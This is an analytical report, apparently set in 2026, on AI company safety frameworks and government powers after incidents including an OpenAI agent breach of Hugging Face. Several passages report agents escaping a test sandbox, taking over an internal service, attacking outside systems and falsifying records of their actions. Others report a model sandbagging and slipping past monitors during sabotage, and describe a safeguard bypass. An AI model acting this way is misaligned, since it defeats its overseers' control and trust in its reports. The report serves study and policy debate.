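In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Anthropic is still judging its own products, but it is at least treating incidents as evidence, which makes its safety case more credible than one that no event could change.

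In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government could not investigate the breach or warn anyone about it. A duty to report promptly might have shortened that delay, but better interpretability would not have.

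### Safeguards that failed and safeguards that were absent

According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany has argued that the Hugging Face breach shows containment and monitoring are "disproven". Henry disagrees. Shoshany has a point about containment, because agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox. But chain-of-thought monitoring was not running on those tests, so the breach does not show that it fails. No one has reported that interpretability was used, so the breach provides no evidence about whether it works. Henry, who builds probes himself, admits he has not shown that they would work against agents that know about them.

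The distinction between missing and failing safeguards matters most for deciding what to do next. A developer can switch on a missing safeguard, and a government could require it, but a safeguard that fails while running needs better technology. Both kinds of gap add to the total risk. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous activity wherever it runs but covers only half of a developer's work. It catches 45 per cent overall. Perfecting the monitor would raise that to 50 per cent, while extending it to all the work would raise it to 90. OpenAI is now trying to extend its monitoring to every case where a model is connected to tools.

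These incidents give some support to the claim that partial measures can reduce risk from current models. In the most serious breach, the models were running without protections that OpenAI already had. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, restoring the instructions and software that customers use cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent. People also discovered the incidents, repaired much of the damage and changed their procedures. However, the evidence for the 99 per cent reduction comes from OpenAI, which has the most reason to want that result.

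Advocates of a halt can reply that developers will always have reasons to leave a safeguard off. The research model was never for sale, so a rule that applied only before a public release might not have covered it. OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks and restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. If a leading company can do this with a model that people can still shut down, the prevention claim looks weak for a superintelligence. However, VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the breach to strengthen security, which suggests that competition does not override every warning.

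An investigator of the breach, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". AISI's findings make that worry more credible. The agents in July wrote thousands of messages and described their intentions in plain language, yet OpenAI took more than a week after the attack began to identify them as the attackers. If a later model could plan the same attack without writing the plan down, investigators would have much less to read and would need the interpretability tools that nobody reported using this time.

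## What company safety frameworks have changed

OpenAI was not monitoring the research model that helped break into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Companies write frontier safety frameworks to avoid such mistakes by deciding in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires, but they will still choose the wrong safeguards if they misjudge a model's ability.

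### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much lower bar than extinction. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

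A model goes through these steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, they have already chosen a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can ask for a deeper investigation, such as attempts by outside experts to bring out the dangerous ability.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work.
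4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

A mistake at any one of these steps can undo good work at the others, unlike in defence in depth, where one layer can make up for another's failure. If a company had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the four steps right (the threshold, the test, the safeguards and the final decision), and the steps were independent, its chance of getting all four right would be only about 66 per cent.

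The thresholds are hard to set. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as extremely high, and says it is unclear how much proof of safety OpenAI would accept. Companies can also change which risks they track. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

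OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but that company's conduct can still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

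Tests may come too late or stop being informative. OpenAI routinely tests models before deployment, but it tests a model still in training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. Underestimating a model can therefore delay the test that would correct the estimate. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become so easy by August 2026 that they no longer distinguished between its strongest models. The post also says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

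### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time it had placed any model at that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

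An outside test by AISI later supported the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

The table compares what OpenAI wrote in April 2025 with what it did when a model reached the threshold.

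| Written policy | Conduct in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards for safeguards | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls and continued work that did |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, 11 days after it could no longer rule out Critical |
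| Protect a Critical model during development | Encrypted saved copies, isolated Astra's work and monitored all of its use of tools |
| Release only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September |

OpenAI can argue that it respected the first rule, because the halt was meant to last only until it had specified standards, and it was already applying stricter ones. But a halt is a weak constraint if the company can end it by specifying those standards itself. It is harder to argue that OpenAI respected the second rule, because it had expected to finish thinking about Critical models before it had one.

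The safeguards delayed OpenAI's training and required more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the model activity it watches. That figure does not cover all of OpenAI's computing, although Constantin calls it "a fifth of the machine".

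As Nanda had recommended, the monitoring uses classifiers that need little compute to read the model's activations and trigger checks that need more. OpenAI now requires this monitoring, a product of interpretability research, whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI paused its training because of the Hugging Face breach, before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. The Critical rating led to tighter controls on Astra, including monitoring of all tool use instead of only tool use during training and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an alignment test that a model must now pass before staff can use it.

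OpenAI's tests suggest that the released model behaves better than its predecessor. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks modelled on those in the Hugging Face incident, and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra might have recognised some of these tests, and on 9 September OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

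The same model, Astra, is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. The rating therefore led OpenAI to rely more on monitoring just as its models were becoming better at evading it. OpenAI considered Astra's improved behaviour and the company's other safeguards enough to compensate, but it was judging a product it wanted to sell.

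OpenAI tightened its procedures further in the autumn. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A faster way to stop output would have made little difference before the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had yet decided to use it.

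### What Project Glasswing bought

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release and gave it to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle News. The notes in *Project Glasswing* explain that probes monitored the partners' use of the model for misuse but did not block it, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers.

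Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a nine-week head start, which Anthropic had warned might be far too short. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, the company said it expected AI to advance substantially within months, while defending the world's computer systems "might take years".

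Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent therefore had a recorded fix seven months after Glasswing began. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not show, and a single repair in widely used software can protect millions of people. Even so, the count suggests that repairs are limited mostly by a shortage of people and time, which a better tool for finding flaws would not solve.

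Large companies can fix security flaws faster than small open-source projects, which may have nobody to do the work. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, with close to 1.4 per cent exploited, about the same share as before. That implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Mythos may not have caused any of the increase, and the figures cannot show how many attacks Glasswing prevented, but they give little support to the hope that defenders have gained a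 clear advantage.

Restricting the model also kept it away from attackers during those nine weeks, which may have been the larger benefit. That benefit could last only as long as Anthropic's lead, and after that the outcome would depend on its competitors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, and OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra four months after Glasswing began.

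It is unclear how much Anthropic's framework contributed to the decision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company still left cyberattacks out of its core threat models in August. Anthropic's most visible act of restraint in 2026 therefore concerned a danger that its main risk report covered less than weapons or automated research. Glasswing is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable model, but weaker evidence that a written threshold was the reason.

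### Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model

Staged release works only while the developer controls access. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, as Forkast explains. AISI calls the growing hacking ability of such models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less dangerous. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

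Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Its predecessor had failed 67 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the ability to attack a computer probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Someone with the weights could also train the missing knowledge back in.

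Moonshot still accepted a weaker product to limit misuse, and nobody can switch this safeguard off with a simple instruction. For released weights, this modest protection may be more useful than a stronger filter that users can delete. It does not replace deciding whether to publish the weights at all.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. AI meets the threshold if it has doubled the pace of progress compared with before AI assistance, or if Anthropic expects it to. The danger is that new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

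The threshold depends on the speed of research, which is difficult to measure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its low rating for this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR criticised the survey's number of responses, wording and lack of detail. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

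Anthropic was less certain in private than in its public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the version Anthropic showed METR. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic nevertheless added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of the indicators in the private report to calculate that research was going 1.97 times as fast. Publicly describing that figure as less than two was accurate, but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its own threshold.

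METR published its criticism in November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They compared how quickly Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of tests since October 2025 with the rate over the previous year and a half. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

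The threshold of two lies well inside those ranges, so the measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The result also depends on whether only acceleration caused by AI counts. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and the rest of the increase came from other causes, such as changes in staff or computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

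Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based it on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that Cotra was right about the present. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny contributed, though Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion without it.

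The announcement did not delay Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, because the company had released them the day before. In the same month, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a threshold in one company's policy, such a law would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

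The effect of a safety framework depends heavily on where the company sets its thresholds. OpenAI would halt development at its equivalent threshold, the Critical level for self-improvement, but a model reaches that level only if it is a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months in a row, it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic would fall far short of the second test. A commitment to halt is of little use if the company is unlikely to recognise in time that a model has reached the threshold.

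### How much outsiders can check

METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, but it could not show why it had reached them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that details of how to speed up AI research could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question where even METR and Anthropic staff were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

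Earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, removed nothing at Anthropic's request and changed none of their conclusions, although the company had the right to block publication. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal report, not the data behind it. In November, METR had much better access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but it could publish less of what it saw. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full assessment. Officials could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

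Under Anthropic's existing rules, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so for the August edition, according to Mowshowitz. METR took no payment for its November work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. That removes one obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the company's permission to come back.

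OpenAI began a broader experiment in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Goodfire and Transluce could use interpretability to check some of OpenAI's claims. The most useful result would be a published finding that OpenAI disliked.

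### Whether frameworks bind companies or follow them

The best evidence that a framework can bind a company is OpenAI's treatment of Astra. OpenAI defined Critical cyber ability in April 2025 and used the same definition 16 months later, although a narrower one would have been convenient. It then accepted delays, higher computing costs and a product that sometimes interrupts legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these interruptions could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the threshold was written down, employees, journalists and rivals could also judge the company against it and notice that OpenAI had promised a halt but carried out a partial pause.

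Other evidence suggests that frameworks follow what companies have already decided to do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its rules just as its models reach the highest thresholds. OpenAI's longest delays began after a breach that its framework had failed to prevent. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over a danger outside its core threat models, yet it did not announce that it had met its research threshold until after it had released its latest models.

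The two explanations make different predictions about OpenAI's revision. If the framework constrains the company's decisions, the new version should keep the promise of a halt and state which safeguards would end it, so that outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met the conditions. If the framework follows the company's decisions, the revision will probably replace the halt with a description of what OpenAI did for Astra. Isolation and monitoring would still reduce risk in that case, but nobody could rely on the framework to stop a project that the company wanted to continue.

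So far, the frameworks appear to have changed how companies release dangerous models more than whether they release them. Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model to the public nine weeks after holding one back, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The delays led to real improvements in security. Advocates of a halt want releases delayed until someone solves the underlying problem, and neither company has shown that its framework could delay a release that long.

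## What governments have been able to require or stop

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can still rewrite it. New York has passed a similar law, the European Union now enforces duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the US government has invited developers to show it their most capable models early. These measures mostly produce information. When the US government cut off public access to two frontier models in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

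### The rules in late 2026

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each release, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
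| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document models, with extra safety duties for the most powerful | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but officials can seek a recall |
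| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, with the details of its framework undisclosed | Developers who volunteer | Give the government early access to models with strong hacking ability | None | None |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, a threshold far below extinction. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must explain how they test for these risks and what they do about them. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This includes models that are never offered for sale,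 such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

California's attorney general can sue a developer that hides an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. The maximum fine in Europe for the same company would be about $900 million. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than California's fine does, but it requires someone to discover the violation.

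The 10²⁶ threshold will also exclude increasingly capable models. Barnett's estimates suggest that the computation needed for a given ability falls at least threefold each year. A year from now, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 3 × 10²⁵, and would fall outside the definition. To account for this, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

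New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules on reporting, so New York can strengthen the law without returning to the legislature. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

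The EU has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The office can use these powers before a disaster happens, but developers do not need approval to release a model.

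Before August, the European Commission could not investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to change anything or fine them, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission still prefers what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and told developers that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". These private talks may well persuade a company to delay a release or add a safeguard, but they leave little public record, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new powers have had any effect.

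President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), seeks voluntary cooperation from AI developers. They can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

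The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Agencies had until 1 August to set up the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Congress and the public therefore cannot judge whether early access has improved any model.

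### A breach that fell outside the law

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53, and California decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
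- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only remaining ground for requiring a report under SB 53. The law exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, and METR found that some had falsified records of their actions. A lawyer could argue that this counted, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state read the law more narrowly, and its spokesperson said SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

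The definition makes the law a poor source of early warnings, because three of the four kinds of incident must cause harm before anyone has to report them. The deadline would also have been a problem. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If that discovery had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the breach, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 8 July, three days before it.

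There are few other signs of what SB 53 has achieved. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, so outsiders cannot count the reports developers have filed before then.

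Officials have had to rely on older powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach. Fifteen states demanded answers in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. An investigation after the event can expose negligence and make other companies more careful, but none of these steps is a finding that OpenAI broke a law.

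California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach, though he is not a neutral judge. A shutdown switch alone would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and chose to continue testing. An auditor might have helped more by asking why no monitor was running.

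Since the breach, California has moved back towards that stricter approach. In September, Newsom issued an executive order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed two laws that set up a system of independent auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. All three remain proposals.

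SB 53 does not seem to have used up the political will for stronger laws, as some fear weak laws do. Californian politicians began asking for more within a year of signing it, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now says that SB 53 needs strengthening. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a way to generate the evidence that later policy needs. In this case, however, the breach did more to change minds than anything a developer filed under the law, and most of the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators whom OpenAI had invited in.

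### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Law professor Oren Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

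Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the evidence thin. The government had told the company about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no company could release a new one.

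*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the models came back in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass. Around 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and it released the model more widely on 9 July. The request was based on voluntary agreements between the companies and a government testing body.

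The episode shows that the US government can take a leading model out of use in an evening, before anyone has demonstrated that it did harm, if the developer controls access and obeys. Advocates of a halt have often been told that governments cannot act this quickly. But withdrawing one company's product for 19 days is much easier than stopping development across an industry. Anthropic kept its weights, staff and other models, and the directive did not require it to stop training.

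It is much less clear that the government could do the same to a company that resisted. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, and the president had ruled out mandatory licensing under his own order ten days earlier. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may obey without challenging its legal authority. An informal system also lets officials treat one company more harshly than another for reasons unrelated to safety.

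Outsiders cannot check whether the government had good reason to act. Anthropic wanted its product back, which gave it a strong incentive to play down the bypass, and the government may have held evidence it could not share. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process could let a court or an independent panel see classified evidence without publishing it.

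The directive's scope was poorly matched to the danger. It did not target American criminals who knew the bypass, and Anthropic's American employees could keep using the models. In practice, organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems also lost access to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the next directive without withdrawing the model from everyone, but a directive of this kind would then do less to limit misuse within the United States.

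Events at OpenAI exposed a larger gap, because the government was reviewing the product while the danger that month came from the company's own tests. Between 26 June and 9 July, while officials were holding back GPT-5.6 over its hacking ability, OpenAI's security staff were dealing with agents that had escaped from a test and taken over an internal service. Two days after the wider release, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model broke into Hugging Face.

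### Approving a model and stopping one

Most proposals for AI regulation focus on whether to release a model. Perez argues that law also needs rules for stopping a system already in use, and that the phrase "kill switch" makes it easy to overlook how much those rules must settle. His simplest example is an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone was allowed to press it. The man died ten days later.

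Perez asks four things of any system for stopping a machine. The table applies them to the two events of the summer.

| Question | Anthropic's models in June | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| What is it technically possible to stop? | All access, but not access by nationality alone | The agents, at OpenAI or at Hugging Face |
| Who has the authority? | The Commerce Department, on an unstated legal basis | Each company, over its own systems |
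| What evidence is enough? | One bypass, whose importance Anthropic disputed | Two security alerts were not enough to end the tests |
| Whose judgment counts? | The government's, over the developer's objection | That of OpenAI's staff, who let testing continue or resume |

A better shutdown mechanism would not have fixed either case. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within seconds of an order, but no American law specific to AI lets an official give that order. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems but does not specify who may order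 its use or on what evidence.

Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. For deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority. For vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means were more often missing. A new law could provide the missing authority fairly quickly, but providing the technical means also takes engineering.

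The 80 per cent figure is better evidence that people often let a harmful system run than that they could not have stopped it. The database collects cases in which harm occurred, so it may omit systems that somebody switched off in time, and the figure therefore does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. The two language models may also have made some of the same mistakes.

Stopping an AI agent may also be harder than stopping any earlier machine, because an agent can work against the attempt. Perez draws a useful lesson from trains. A train travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a braking distance of

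*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

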